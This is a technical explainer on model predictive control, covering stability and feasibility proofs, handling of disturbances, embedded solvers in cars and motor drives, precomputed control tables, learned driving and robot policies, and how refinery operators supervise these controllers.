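1. Suppose the problem has a solution now. At *x* = 0.9, for example, the three moves −1, −1 and −1 lead to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.
2. The controller makes the first move. If the model is exact, the plant arrives at 0.8, as planned.
3. Drop the first move from the plan. The other two still lead to 0.6 and 0.2, and they still respect every limit.
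4. The plan is now one move short. Its last state, 0.2, is in the terminal set, so some permitted move keeps the plant in the set. One such move is −0.4, which leads to 0.
5. The plan −1, −1, −0.4 therefore respects every limit and ends in the terminal set, so the new problem has at least one solution. The same argument applies at every later step.

The controller doesn't have to follow this shifted plan, and the optimizer will often find a better one. But because the shifted plan exists, engineers only need to check that the first problem has a solution. Researchers still use this argument for new kinds of controller, and *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) applies it to one that predicts from recorded data.

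The proof also covers equipment that can only be on or off, although the safe states may then form separate regions. In their textbook *Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl give the example of a tank with two coolers, each either off or running at 90% to 100% of capacity. With a short horizon, the controller can start from some temperatures but not from others that lie between them.

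### Why the total cost falls

A terminal set alone does not make a controller stable. Suppose the controller that minimizes *u*² looks one step ahead and must end that step with the state between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.3, it applies no input and the state rises to 0.6. It then applies −0.2, the smallest permitted correction, and the state reaches 1, where it must apply −1 at every step to stay. This controller always has a permitted move, but it never returns the state to 0, although a single input of −0.6 at the start would have done so and no further input would have been needed.

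Theorists prevent this by adding a terminal cost, *F*, for the state at the end of the plan. If *L* is the cost of one step, the total cost of a plan is:

*J* = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *L*<sub>1</sub> + … + *L*<sub>*N*−1</sub> + *F*(*x<sub>N</sub>*)

From every state in the terminal set, there must be a permitted move that keeps the plant in the set and satisfies:

*F*(next *x*) ≤ *F*(*x*) − *L*(*x*, *u*)

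The terminal cost must therefore fall by at least the cost of the move. When the controller shifts its plan, it drops *L*<sub>0</sub> from the total and appends one such move, which adds *L* but lowers *F* by at least as much. The shifted plan therefore has a total cost of at most *J* − *L*<sub>0</sub>, and the new optimal plan's cost is no higher than that.

In the example, let each step cost *x*² + *u*², and let the terminal set run from −0.5 to 0.5. From anywhere in that set, the input −2*x* brings the state to 0 in one step, at a cost of *x*² + 4*x*² = 5*x*², so the terminal cost can be *F* = 5*x*². With a two-step horizon, the best plan from 0.8 is −1 and −1, which leads to 0.6 and 0.2 and has a total cost of 3.2, including 1.64 for the first step. The shifted plan from 0.6 is −1 and −0.4, and its cost is 1.56, exactly 1.64 less. The optimizer finds a slightly better plan with a cost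 of 1.53, and one step later the cost is down to about 0.22.

The total cost cannot fall below zero, so the cost of each step must shrink toward zero. A step has zero cost only at the target, so the state must move toward the target. *Model Predictive Control* compares this to a mechanical system that loses energy through friction until it comes to rest. A full proof of stability must also show that a small deviation has a small total cost, which ensures that the controller doesn't respond to it with a large excursion.

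*Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) reviews conditions which guarantee that a controller with limits will always have a permitted move. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann) shows that, for linear plants with quadratic costs, a controller with a long enough horizon needs no terminal set, provided it starts at some distance from the edge of the largest safe set. Limon and colleagues instead multiply the terminal cost by a large number. From a suitable range of starting states, the optimal plan then ends in the terminal set even though no constraint requires it.

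### Allowing for disturbances

All of this assumes that the plant arrives where the plan predicted. Suppose a disturbance *w* of up to 0.2 in either direction acts at every step:

next *x* = 2*x* + *u* + *w*

A state of 0.9 was safe before. If the disturbance is now 0.2 at every step, then even under the strongest correction the state goes to 1.0, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4 and 4.0, at which point no permitted move is left.

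At the edge of the new safe set, *r*, the strongest correction must keep the state within the set despite the worst disturbance. This requires 2*r* − 1 + 0.2 ≤ *r*, so *r* can be at most 0.8. If the disturbance can exceed 0.5, this plant has no safe set, because a single disturbance can push the state from 0 to a point from which the controller may be unable to recover.

To restore the proof, designers plan with tighter limits than the real ones and leave the difference as room for disturbances. Deciding how much room to leave is difficult. If the controller carried out a whole plan without correcting it, the deviation could reach 0.2 after one step, 0.6 after two, 1.4 after three and 6.2 after five. Because 6.2 exceeds the limit of 4, no five-step plan would be possible.

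In practice the controller will correct deviations as they appear, and tube MPC includes these corrections in the calculation. It plans a path as if there were no disturbances and adds a simple rule that pulls the plant back toward the path. If *z* is the planned state and *v* the planned input, the rule in the example could be:

*u* = *v* − 2(*x* − *z*)

The correction cancels the previous deviation exactly, so the plant stays within 0.2 of the planned path, in a band called the tube. The correction needs up to 0.4 of the input, which leaves 0.6 for the plan. The planned state must stay within 3.8. No disturbance affects the planned path, so the shifted-plan proof applies to it without change. With inputs of up to 0.6, the planned state is safe between −0.6 and 0.6. The plant can be 0.2 further out, which gives the same limit of 0.8 as before.

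Suppose the planned moves from 0.5 are −0.6, −0.6 and −0.4, which take the plant to 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A disturbance of 0.2 in the first step brings the plant to 0.6 instead of 0.4. The controller then adds a correction of −0.4 to the planned −0.6. Without another disturbance, the plant arrives at 0.2 as planned.

The safety margin keeps a refinery away from its best operating point, which usually lies at the limits. Some methods therefore use less restrictive conditions. *Once upon a time step* (2023) considers disturbances and model errors over a single interval, and requires only that a permitted input will exist at the next one. In the example, it would be enough to choose *u* so that 2*x* + *u* lies between −0.6 and 0.6. Where disturbances have no firm bound, Nikolaou proposes that a controller can instead require each CV to stay within its limits with a chosen probability. This requirement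 is weaker than a guarantee that a permitted plan will always exist.

### Plans that are only good enough

The proofs so far also assume that the optimizer finds the best plan. With a nonlinear model the problem is usually not convex, so the search may stop at a plan that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed in 1999 that a controller can be stable without finding the best plan. The shifted plan's total cost is already *L*<sub>0</sub> lower than the previous plan's, and the controller can compute the shifted plan without searching. The solver can start from this plan and improve it for as long as time allows. If it finds nothing better, the controller uses the shifted plan. In the earlier example, the shifted plan cost 1.56 and the best one 1.53, so the search lowered the cost by only about 2%.

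Inside the terminal set, near the target, the plan's total cost must also not exceed the terminal cost. Otherwise, the controller might make large moves in response to a tiny deviation. If the shifted plan fails this test, the controller can replace it with the moves of the simple rule that holds the plant in the terminal set. The proof is also more complicated because the controller's next move now depends on its previous plan as well as on the plant's state, so two identical plants in the same state may behave differently.

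The shifted plan can also make a less reliable controller safer. In *Input-To-State Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers for Linear Systems*, Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues combine the shifted plan with the moves of any other controller, even an unstable one. The best combination is easy to calculate while the plant runs.

### Why profit needs an extra condition

An economic objective breaks a different part of the argument. The proof of stability needs a cost that is lowest at the target, but a plant may briefly earn more away from its best steady state. Suppose a plant's revenue in each interval equals its input, *u*, and its expense equals the square of the previous interval's input, *p*. Its cost is *p*² − *u*. The best constant input is 0.5, which costs −0.25 per interval. Raising the input to 1 lowers the cost to −0.75 for one interval but adds an expense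 of 1 in the next. The total cost over the horizon may therefore rise from one step to the next even when the controller is working correctly.

For this plant the proof can be repaired by counting the later payment earlier. If each interval's cost also includes *u* − *p*, and 0.25 is added so that the best steady state costs nothing, the result is:

*p*² − *u* + 0.25 + (*u* − *p*) = (*p* − 0.5)²

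The new cost is zero at the best steady state and positive everywhere else, as the proof requires. Over a whole plan, the added terms *u* − *p* cancel except for the first and last inputs. Both are fixed if the plan must end at the steady state, so the same plan minimizes the old and new costs. Theorists call a plant strictly dissipative if it allows such a correction.

*Model Predictive Control* notes that many nonlinear systems perform better on average when they oscillate than when they stay at a steady state. For example, if a plant earned money from each change in its input, a controller that maximized profit would swing the input between its limits for ever. Even then, an economic controller whose plans must end at a steady state will, in the long run, do at least as well on average as it would by staying there.

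### What happens when an assumption fails

Nikolaou lists seven assumptions behind the basic proof of stability. The first problem must have a solution, and the plan must be able to reach the target within the horizon. The model must be exact, there must be no disturbances, and the controller must know the state of the plant. The limits must not change, and the solver must find the best plan exactly. Robust methods replace the assumption of no disturbances with a bound on their size. In the example, each of these failures can be enough to lose control:

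| Assumption | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Deviations grow by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2 | The safe set shrinks from 1 to 0.91 |
| Disturbances of at most 0.2 | A disturbance of 0.3 persists | From 0.8, the state goes to 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.3 and 3.9, and then no move is permitted |
| Known state | The sensor reads 0.8 when the state is 0.9 | A move meant to end at 1 ends at 1.2, from which the plant cannot recover |
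| Constant limits | An operator cuts the largest input from 1 to 0.8 | The safe set shrinks to 0.8, so a plant at 0.9 is lost |
| A plan within the limits | The solver stops early at 0.9 and returns −0.7 | The state moves to 1.1, from which the plant cannot recover |

Bounding the size of disturbances may not be enough if the analysis covers only one disturbance pattern. Nikolaou simulated an unstable plant under a simple controller with a limited output. A constant disturbance of 0.26 did no lasting harm, but a pulse of the same size made the plant diverge.

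A solver may only approximately satisfy the requirement to end exactly at the target, and the proof then no longer strictly applies. Replacing the exact target with a narrow band around it solves this problem. Nikolaou also describes a linear controller, optimal by a standard criterion, that becomes unstable when its parameters change by less than four parts in a million. He warns that MPC could have similar weaknesses.

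Allowing for model errors can require a much slower controller. Vuthandam and colleagues tested this in 1995 on part of a simulated heavy-oil column from a Shell benchmark. With movement weights of about 0.1, the controller was unstable, and adding a condition on the end of the plan did not help while the weights were small. With weights of about 11, they could prove it stable despite the model errors they allowed for. Their conditions were sufficient but not necessary, so smaller weights might also have worked.

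### Why industry managed without the proofs

Industry had used MPC for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous proof of stability for a version with limits. Much of the early academic work dealt with linear plants without limits, although the condition that a plan should end at the target dates back to the 1970s. Rawlings and Muske published an influential proof for linear plants with limits in 1993. In their 2003 survey, Qin and Badgwell found that no product made full use of such results and that practitioners did not see stability as a serious problem. Practitioners worried more about questions such as when a model is good enough to end the plant test or why a controller is performing poorly.

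One reason is that most refinery units are stable. If the example's plant halved its deviations instead of doubling them, the next state would be 0.5*x* + *u*. Even at the upper limit of 4, every permitted input would then lead to a state between 1 and 3. A controller that looked only one step ahead would always have a permitted move. The step-response models in many products cannot represent an unstable plant. Industrial controllers also usually have soft limits on their CVs, so a plan that leaves the MVs where they are is normally permitted.

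Nikolaou points out that long prediction horizons also help. If the heater's controller plans 10 moves at one-minute intervals and predicts 100 minutes ahead, the outlet temperature has 90 minutes to settle after the last move. It needs only about 80, so the plan ends close to a steady state even without a terminal set.

DMC-plus comes closer to the theory. Qin and Badgwell explain that, for a stable plant, a large enough penalty on the last planned move has nearly the same effect as requiring the plan to end at the target. They judge that this penalty and the automatic shut-off effectively make the controller stable when the model is exact. Switching off is tolerable in a refinery because the PID loops keep running and a stable unit settles by itself, but it would be a poor response for a plant whose deviations double every minute.

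A stable plant can become unstable under MPC. Nikolaou gives an example in which the model leaves out a short delay, about 15% of the plant's time constant, and the controller has a hard limit on its CV. The CV returns to its target after disturbances of up to 1.70, but a disturbance of 1.75 causes growing oscillations, which a simulation with a disturbance of 1.70 would not have shown. Removing the limit makes the controller stable for disturbances of any size.

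Qin and Badgwell did not share the practitioners' confidence. They argued that because simulation cannot cover every combination of active limits, it would be far better to build an algorithm that is stable in all of them. But they also found much of the theory unready for use, writing that most methods for handling model errors "will not work for something as simple as a setpoint change." A terminal set that is safe for one target may not be safe for the next, and in a refinery the target optimizer can change the target every minute.

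Size is another obstacle. *Model Predictive Control* explains that exact safe sets can be computed for linear plants only when the plants have far fewer states than typical industrial problems, and usually can't be computed for nonlinear plants. In practice, engineers have to use simulation to estimate where a controller can safely start. A simpler terminal set, such as an ellipsoid around the target, makes the calculation easier but may exclude safe states. The textbook recommends a terminal cost more readily than a terminal set, since the cost adds little or no complexity and usually improves performance.

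Qin and Badgwell expected infinite prediction horizons to become standard and guarantees that hold despite model errors to reach commercial products eventually. No later public survey appears to have checked, product by product, whether this happened. The exceptions to the basic proof have not changed much. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) still lists disturbances, estimation errors, changing limits and incomplete solutions as cases that need additional analysis, all of which a refinery controller can encounter in a single day.

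## Solving the problem in time, or computing the answers in advance

A solver that stops before it has finished is seldom a problem in a refinery, where an industrial PC has about a minute for each solution. Cars and power converters allow much less time. Ferreau, Almér and colleagues, in *Embedded Optimization Methods for Industrial Automatic Control*, give these typical intervals:

| Application | Time between solutions | Solutions per hour |
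|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Seconds to minutes | 60, at one a minute |
| Cars | 10 to 100 milliseconds | 36,000 to 360,000 |
| Power electronics | 20 to 1,000 microseconds | 3.6 million to 180 million |

A refinery operator can overrule a strange control move, but not a hundred times a second. Ferreau and colleagues therefore make autonomy part of their definition of embedded optimization. The solver must deliver a good enough answer within a fixed time, on limited hardware, with no operator to block the result. Even a slow optimizer can meet this definition. Their example is a computer in the hull of a container ship that calculates for minutes, provided the ship then uses the result without human supervision.

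### Fitting a solver into a car

A car's microcontroller executes billions of instructions per second, about a hundredth of a desktop processor's rate. It has a few megabytes of working memory, must start at −40°C, and usually runs more than ten other feedback loops. A problem that takes 1 millisecond on a desktop computer could therefore take 100 milliseconds in a car, or a second if the controller gets only a tenth of the processor's time. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Automotive Applications of Model Predictive Control*, warn that many research papers estimate speed from desktop tests without accounting for this slowdown. They add that memory often runs out before computing time does. By comparison, a PID loop needs to keep only three gains and two other values in memory.

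Carmakers are reluctant to pay for a better processor, so engineers simplify the problem instead, and this can change the objective. In a series hybrid car, the engine only drives a generator, and a battery covers the difference between the generator's output and what the motor needs. Controllers that minimized fuel use directly needed long horizons and complicated models. *An Industry Perspective on MPC in Large Volumes Applications* (Di Cairano, 2012) describes a controller that instead minimized abrupt changes in engine power, which waste fuel. It ran in a prototype car on hardware like that in production cars and improved fuel economy by about 5% compared with advanced conventional strategies.

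### When the deadline comes first

The number of steps a solver needs varies from problem to problem. It often rises when a disturbance pushes several variables to their limits at once, so the solver may be late just when the machine most needs an answer. The controller must still send a command, which can be the next move of its old plan, the solver's unfinished answer, or the output of a simpler rule.

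Take a plant with one state and one input:

next *x* = *x* + *u*, with *u* between −1 and 1

Suppose each step costs the square of the next state plus the square of the input. From a state of 3, the best three-move plan is −1, −1 and −0.5, which takes the state to 2, 1 and 0.5. The controller makes the first move, but a disturbance takes the state to 0.4 instead of 2, and the solver then misses its deadline. If the controller uses the old plan's next move, −1, the state goes to −0.6. If the solver misses again, the old plan's last move, −0.5, takes the state to −1.1, which is further from the target than it was before the first miss.

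The simple rule *u* = −*x*/2 uses the new measurement, so it would have brought the state to 0.2 and then 0.1. Without the disturbance, the old plan would have been fine. In a plant with limits on its CVs, the old plan may also keep a CV within a limit that the simple rule would break.

The unfinished answer may be good enough, especially if the solver starts from a good guess. Suppose the state is 1.6 and the controller plans one move. It has to minimize (1.6 + *u*)² + *u*², and the best move is −0.8. A gradient method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, then cuts off any part of the answer that exceeds a limit. With a step size of 0.1, each repetition removes 40% of the remaining error:

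| Starting guess | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.63 |
| −0.7, from the previous solution | −0.74 | −0.76 | −0.78 |

Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky explain that such methods need little code and memory but converge slowly. Active-set and interior-point methods converge in fewer steps, but each step requires solving a system of linear equations, often with software libraries that are hard to fit on a small processor.

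For nonlinear models, many engineers use the real-time iteration scheme. At each interval, the controller approximates the problem around its latest plan as a quadratic program, solves that program once, without iterating to convergence, and sends the first move. It improves the plan again at the next interval, using new measurements. *In-Vehicle Realization of Nonlinear MPC for Gasoline Two-Stage Turbocharging Airpath Control* tested this scheme in a modified production car on a dynamometer and a test track. The controller ran on a prototyping platform, which may be more capable than a production unit.

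Proofs show that a feasible plan can be enough for stability, but cars rarely meet the conditions those proofs require. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky report that automotive controllers have made little use of terminal sets, because horizons are short and disturbances could leave the problem with no solution. Engineers usually soften the limits on the outputs instead.

### An engine and a gas compressor

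General Motors scheduled an MPC engine controller for production starting in 2018. *Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018) describes how it coordinates the throttle, the turbocharger's wastegate, and the timing of the intake and exhaust valves to track the torque the driver requests with the pedal while using as little fuel as possible. The controller solves an optimization problem at every sampling instant on the engine's ordinary control unit. It switches between several linear models as operating conditions change, and a Kalman filter estimates what the sensors cannot measure.

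General Motors and the software firm ODYS also designed a controller for a continuously variable transmission, which can set any gear ratio within a range. According to *Supervisory Model Predictive Control of a Powertrain with a Continuously Variable Transmission* (2018), the controller chooses the gear ratio and the engine torque together. MPC has spread more slowly to other parts of the car. In *AutoMPC*, Schildbach and Pflughaupt (2025) call MPC a standard tool for making automated vehicles follow a planned path, but still see its computing demands and complexity as the main obstacles to using it in production vehicles.

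ABB needed an answer every millisecond to control the electric drive of a gas compressor. The drive's rectifier turns alternating current from the grid into direct current, and its inverter turns it back into alternating current for the motor. The controller sets the timing of both, which determines the voltage each produces. Compressor stations are often in remote places with weak grids, where bad weather can make the grid voltage sag and shut the drive down.

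Conventional control gives each device its own task. The rectifier regulates the current and the inverter keeps the motor's power factor high. Suppose the rectifier can normally produce up to 1 unit of voltage and the inverter opposes it with 0.9, which the rectifier can easily balance. If the grid voltage then falls by half, the rectifier can produce at most 0.5, which is too little to stop the current from collapsing. MPC can also lower the inverter's opposing voltage to 0.5, which keeps the current flowing. At the same current and speed, the motor still produces 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, of its earlier torque.

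Besselmann, Van de moortel and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in the Multi-Megawatt Range*, made the problem small enough to solve in time by predicting only the direct current. They treated the grid and motor voltages as constant over the short horizon. The controller used the real-time iteration scheme on a 600-megahertz processor and needed only a small fraction of the processor's computing capacity.

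One test compared MPC with conventional control by connecting the control hardware to a simulated drive and applying a series of voltage dips. Under conventional control, the current overshot when the voltage returned, and the overcurrent protection shut the drive down. MPC kept the current within its limit and the drive running.

Besselmann and colleagues then ran the controller on a real 48-megawatt compressor installation. The controller took over at 2,700 revolutions per minute and followed a series of speed changes up to 3,750 before they stopped the machine after about 27 minutes. The average current followed its target well, but the current had a large ripple, partly because of aggressive tuning. The test showed that MPC could run a machine of this size, but the evidence that it survives voltage dips comes from the simulation.

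ABB now sells drives that combine run-time optimization with answers computed in advance. The semiconductor switches in a large drive can operate only a few hundred times a second without overheating, so the timing of each operation matters. ABB calculates the best switching patterns beforehand and stores them in a table (Geyer, Galang and Wozniak, 2025, *Thinking ahead*). While the motor runs, a model predictive controller sampling about 40,000 times a second shifts the switching times to correct for disturbances. Geyer and colleagues, who work for ABB and were writing in its magazine, report that the method let the company leave out one inverter unit per motor on a water pipeline with ten 5.8-megawatt motors.

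### Why a solver is hard to verify

Tor Arne Johansen, a Norwegian control engineer, reviewed the obstacles to embedded MPC in a 2017 survey. He found that MPC had seen little use in consumer products and safety-critical machines, mainly because numerical optimization is hard to run on small computers and hard to verify. Safety-critical machines need extremely reliable hardware and software, and mass production needs cheap hardware. Johansen studied a safeguard in which a simulator predicts how well the MPC will perform and switches to a simple, highly reliable backup controller if the predicted performance is poor.

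A PID loop evaluates the same short formula each time, while a solver repeats its calculations until the result passes a test. An engineer therefore has to show that the solver will finish in time for every state the machine may reach. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky recommend counting the operations in the worst case. Timing the solver on the actual processor is less precise, and scaling up from desktop times is the least precise. The controller also has to work in thousands of cars that differ slightly from one another.

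MPC is in one respect easier to test than some other controllers. Di Cairano points out that its answer depends only on the current state if the model, limits and weights are fixed. Engineers can therefore test it on a list of states and check the answers. An adaptive controller, which adjusts itself as it runs, has to be tested on whole histories. MPC loses this advantage if the solver starts from its previous plan and stops early, because the answer then depends on that plan too.

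### Replacing the solver with a table

If the answer depends only on the state, engineers can compute it in advance. In the example with one planned move, the controller minimizes (*x* + *u*)² + *u*². Setting the derivative to zero gives:

2(*x* + *u*) + 2*u* = 0, so *u* = −*x*/2

Where this formula gives a move beyond 1 or −1, the best permitted move is the limit itself. The complete solution is a table with three regions:

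| State | Move |
|---|---|
| Below −2 | 1 |
| −2 to 2 | −*x*/2 |
| Above 2 | −1 |

A controller with this table compares the state with two numbers and does at most one multiplication. It makes exactly the same moves as a controller that solves the optimization problem at every step.

Bemporad, Morari and colleagues showed in 2002 that the same approach, now called explicit MPC, works for any linear model with linear limits and a quadratic cost. Given the limits that the best plan reaches, the rest of the problem is a set of linear equations, so the move is a linear function of the state. Each combination of limits has its own region of states and its own formula. At run time the controller finds the region that contains the current state and applies that region's formula.

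The number of regions can grow very quickly. If the plan contains *n* numbers to choose and there are *c* limits, the number of combinations is at most:

1 + *c* + *c*(*c* − 1)/2 + …, continuing up to the number of ways to choose *n* limits out of *c*

| Planned moves in the example | Limits | Largest possible number of regions | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
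| 3 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 616,666 | 21 |

The example stays far below the bound because it is simple. Its regions can be merged back into three, since the outer ones differ only in later moves that the controller never makes. But with a second input and ten moves for each, the bound rises to about 619 billion. The 8-MV catalytic cracker described earlier had about 52 million combinations of limits for its steady state alone, so a table is no use in a refinery.

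Explicit MPC suits small, fast problems. Di Cairano reports controllers that run up to 100 times a second on processors of 10 to 100 megahertz, and one for an electromagnetic engine valve that had only half a millisecond for each computation. The worst-case time to look up an answer in the table is known, and engineers can analyze the controller's stability region by region. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky considered explicit MPC arguably the main way to deploy MPC in cars. To save memory, a controller can store only the regions it visits most and use a backup rule elsewhere.

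Idle-speed control shows the benefit. When the driver turns the steering wheel at a standstill, the power-steering pump suddenly loads the engine and slows it. The controller can admit more air, which takes about 120 milliseconds to affect the torque, or change the spark timing, which takes about 15 milliseconds. A PID-type controller becomes unstable if it makes strong air adjustments, whereas MPC predicts their delayed effect. In Di Cairano's tests, even an MPC that adjusted only the air held the speed much better than the original controller. Bemporad, Di Cairano and Yanakiev recommend designing such a controller in simulation first and then computing its table, because the table immediately shows how complex the controller will be.

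The algorithm that builds the table, however, is too complex to run in the car. If the engine or the requirements change, someone has to compute a new table elsewhere. An online solver only needs new numbers in the same problem, so engineers prefer it when the model changes as the machine runs.

### Training a network to imitate the optimizer

A neural network can replace a table that would be too large. Engineers solve the optimization problem offline for many different states, with no deadline, and train the network to reproduce the answers. Parisini and Zoppoli proposed this in 1995. For the three-region example, a network with two units is enough to copy the optimizer exactly:

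*u* = 1 − max(0, *x*/2 + 1) + max(0, *x*/2 − 1)

At *x* = 4, this gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, as in the table. For larger problems the network is only approximately right, and a small error may break a limit.

In 2018, Hertneck and colleagues proposed a way to handle such errors. They designed an MPC that tolerates a certain error in its own input, much as tube MPC leaves room for disturbances. Then they trained a network to imitate it and tested the network on randomly chosen cases. If the network stays within the permitted error often enough, a statistical bound limits how often it is likely to fail. For example, if 459 independent random trials all succeed, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of such trials would fail, because 0.99<sup>459</sup> is about 0.01. The guarantee applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases, and it assumes that the model's errors stay within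 the bounds used in the design.

Changing the weights normally requires computing new solutions and retraining. The 2025 work on fine-tuning without retraining avoids this by estimating how the optimizer's answers would shift when its settings change. These estimates are less reliable for large changes, especially those that change which limits constrain the answer.

### What behavior cannot reveal

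In the example, the solver, the table and the network make the same move in every state, so nobody could tell from the moves alone which one was running, or whether the machine was searching for its next action or looking it up. Their code would differ, and their computing times might too.

An observer can't infer the objective from the moves either, or tell how far ahead the designer planned. For example, the law *u* = −*x*/2 minimizes (*x* + *u*)² + *u*² over one step, but it also minimizes the sum of 0.5*x*² + *u*² over an infinite horizon, even with the same limits on *u*.

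In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether a given linear control law minimizes some quadratic cost. For a stabilizing law with one input, his test is roughly that the feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Many ordinary laws pass, including some whose designers never wrote down a cost.

The one-state plant shows how this works. Suppose a law removes a fraction *k* of the deviation at each step, so *u* = −*kx*, and the cost is the sum of *q x*² + *u*². If *k* is between 0 and 1, the law is optimal for this weight:

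*q* = *k*² ÷ (1 − *k*)

A law that removes half the deviation is optimal for *q* = 0.5, and one that removes 80% is optimal for *q* = 3.2. With *k* = 1.5 the plant is still stable, and goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. But no weight *q* makes this law optimal, because *u* = −*x* would reach the target at once with a smaller move. If the cost can take any form, though, even this law is optimal, because it minimizes (*u* + 1.5*x*)², which penalizes any departure from the law. We therefore learn little about how a machine works from the fact that it optimizes some cost, unless the form of the cost is restricted.

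Engineers solve the inverse problem in practice. Di Cairano describes a method that chooses an MPC's weights so that, away from its limits, it behaves exactly like a controller the engineers already trust. For example, if the trusted law is *u* = −0.8*x*, a one-step MPC with a weight of 4 on the next state and 1 on the input gives the same moves. The engineers keep the behavior they have tested, and the MPC enforces the limits. The method also avoids some of the tuning, which in the car industry is usually done by people who are not control experts.

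A solver is easier to change than a fixed control law. Suppose a worn actuator can no longer deliver an input larger than 0.6 in magnitude. At a state of 1.6, a solver with the new limit returns −0.6, while the old table still gives −0.8. If energy becomes more expensive and the weight on the input rises from 1 to 3, the solver's answer changes to −0.4. Each change means editing one number instead of rebuilding a table or retraining a network.

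This advantage is smaller when a designer expects the limit to change, because the designer can then make the limit an input to the table. In the example, the rule would be −*x*/2, cut off at the current limit. Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky note that tables can also take reference values and other quantities as inputs, but each one adds to the table's size. Run-time optimization is most useful for changes that nobody planned for, as long as the model remains valid afterward.

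### Learned policies in cars and robots

Partly to save time, several developers have replaced run-time optimization with networks that learn from human driving or from trial and error in simulation. At a presentation in September 2022, Tesla engineers said that optimizing one candidate trajectory took 1 to 5 milliseconds, which was too slow when the car had to consider more than a hundred interactions with other road users. They trained small networks on human driving and on the answers of an offline solver with a looser time limit. This cut the time to about 0.1 milliseconds per candidate, though the car still had to search among the candidates.

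Tesla went further with version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024. Its release notes describe a single network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who led the company's AI software, gave several reasons for the approach. One was that the values behind a human driver's choices, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane, are hard to write down. Another was that a network takes a predictable time to compute. A faster solver would not remove the first problem, because it would still need a written objective.

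The driver-assistance software openpilot, made by comma.ai, moved away from MPC in stages. According to the company's release notes, the neural network took over steering planning in November 2023. The network was still trained on actions that an MPC had calculated, so the steering optimizer had moved from the car to the training process. In August 2025 comma.ai removed MPC from that training too, and in the software's experimental mode it replaced the MPC that controlled speed. The company's researchers argued that learning from human driving makes for a simpler system than engineered rules and improves with more data and computing power.

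In a 2023 comparison on racing drones, Song, Romero and colleagues found that a learned policy beat controllers based on optimal control. They concluded that it won because it had a better objective, not because it optimized more effectively. The conventional controllers first planned a path and then followed it, even when leaving the path would have been faster. The learned policy was rewarded directly for progress through the gates, and training on many variations of the drone prepared it for errors in the model. The racing task had a clear score and a good simulator, whereas a refinery unit has no single score and usually no simulator accurate enough for such training.

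Hwangbo and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network trained in simulation let the four-legged robot ANYmal follow speed commands accurately and get up after falls. The network took about 25 microseconds to choose an action. Other teams have kept the optimizer and added learning to it. Boston Dynamics announced in March 2024 that its four-legged robot Spot would use a learned policy to choose settings for its MPC, which would still compute the movements. The company wanted Spot to fall less often.

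In 2024, Jenelten and colleagues divided the work differently by having an optimizer on board the legged robot ANYmal plan where the feet should go and a learned policy move the legs to follow that plan. The optimizer placed the feet accurately on terrain with few safe footholds, while the policy coped better with slipping and with errors in the robot's map of the ground.

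## Supervising the controller from the control room

Refinery controllers act slowly enough for the control room operator to follow them and step in. The operator watches the MPC along with hundreds of simpler control loops and remains responsible for the unit whether the MPC is on or off.

### What the operator can change

Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduce one screen of an MPC for a catalytic cracker. The screen shows a single CV, the temperature of the regenerator's catalyst bed. The bed is at 579.3 degrees, the controller predicts it will settle at 581.36, and the limits are 400 and 600. The screen also has a switch for the whole controller and a yes-or-no field for whether to control this CV.

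On the heater, the operator's main options would work like this:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Change a limit | The next solution uses the new limit |
| Drop a CV, for example after a thermometer fails | The optimizer ignores that CV and its limits |
| Drop an MV, such as the fuel flow | The operator sets the fuel, and the controller treats it as a disturbance |
| Switch the controller off | The PID loops hold their last setpoints until the operator changes them |

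Elnawawi and colleagues trace the off switch to the culture of the process industries, where operators have a lot of autonomy and expect to be able to turn off anything that behaves erratically.

The regulatory controls that remain need supervision too. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) describes a catalytic cracker that lost half its combustion air when a blower failed. The temperature in the reaction pipe dropped, and a simple loop responded by adding hot catalyst. This would have worked with a normal air supply, but with half the air it made the temperature drop further. The plant's official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so the loop would stop adding catalyst. An operator who falls back on these loops therefore has to know what each one assumes about the plant.

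### How much authority to give

Boder, a control consultant with 39 years in the field, writes in *Switching off* that plants follow one of two policies on what operators may change. Most plants let operators change the limits on manipulated and controlled variables and drop any variable that isn't critical. A few lock most of the limits, so operators can only switch the controller on or off and change the limits they need to run the unit.

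Wide authority lets operators act on things the model leaves out. Suppose the heater's fuel valve starts to stick above 8 units. An operator can lower the maximum from 10 to 8 and keep the rest of the controller running. If the limits are locked, the operator has to find an engineer or switch the whole controller off. Boder adds that locked limits may discourage good operators from thinking about which limits are restricting the plant's performance.

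The argument for locking the limits is that operators can otherwise disable a controller without switching it off. They do this by clamping, which means narrowing the limits on a variable until the controller can hardly move it. Boder once found an optimizer that had almost nothing left to adjust because operators had clamped its variables. If the limits are locked, operators can only switch the controller off, so the problem is visible at once and engineers have to deal with it. Boder thinks the choice between locked and adjustable limits depends on the site and the operators, and gives no figures comparing the two.

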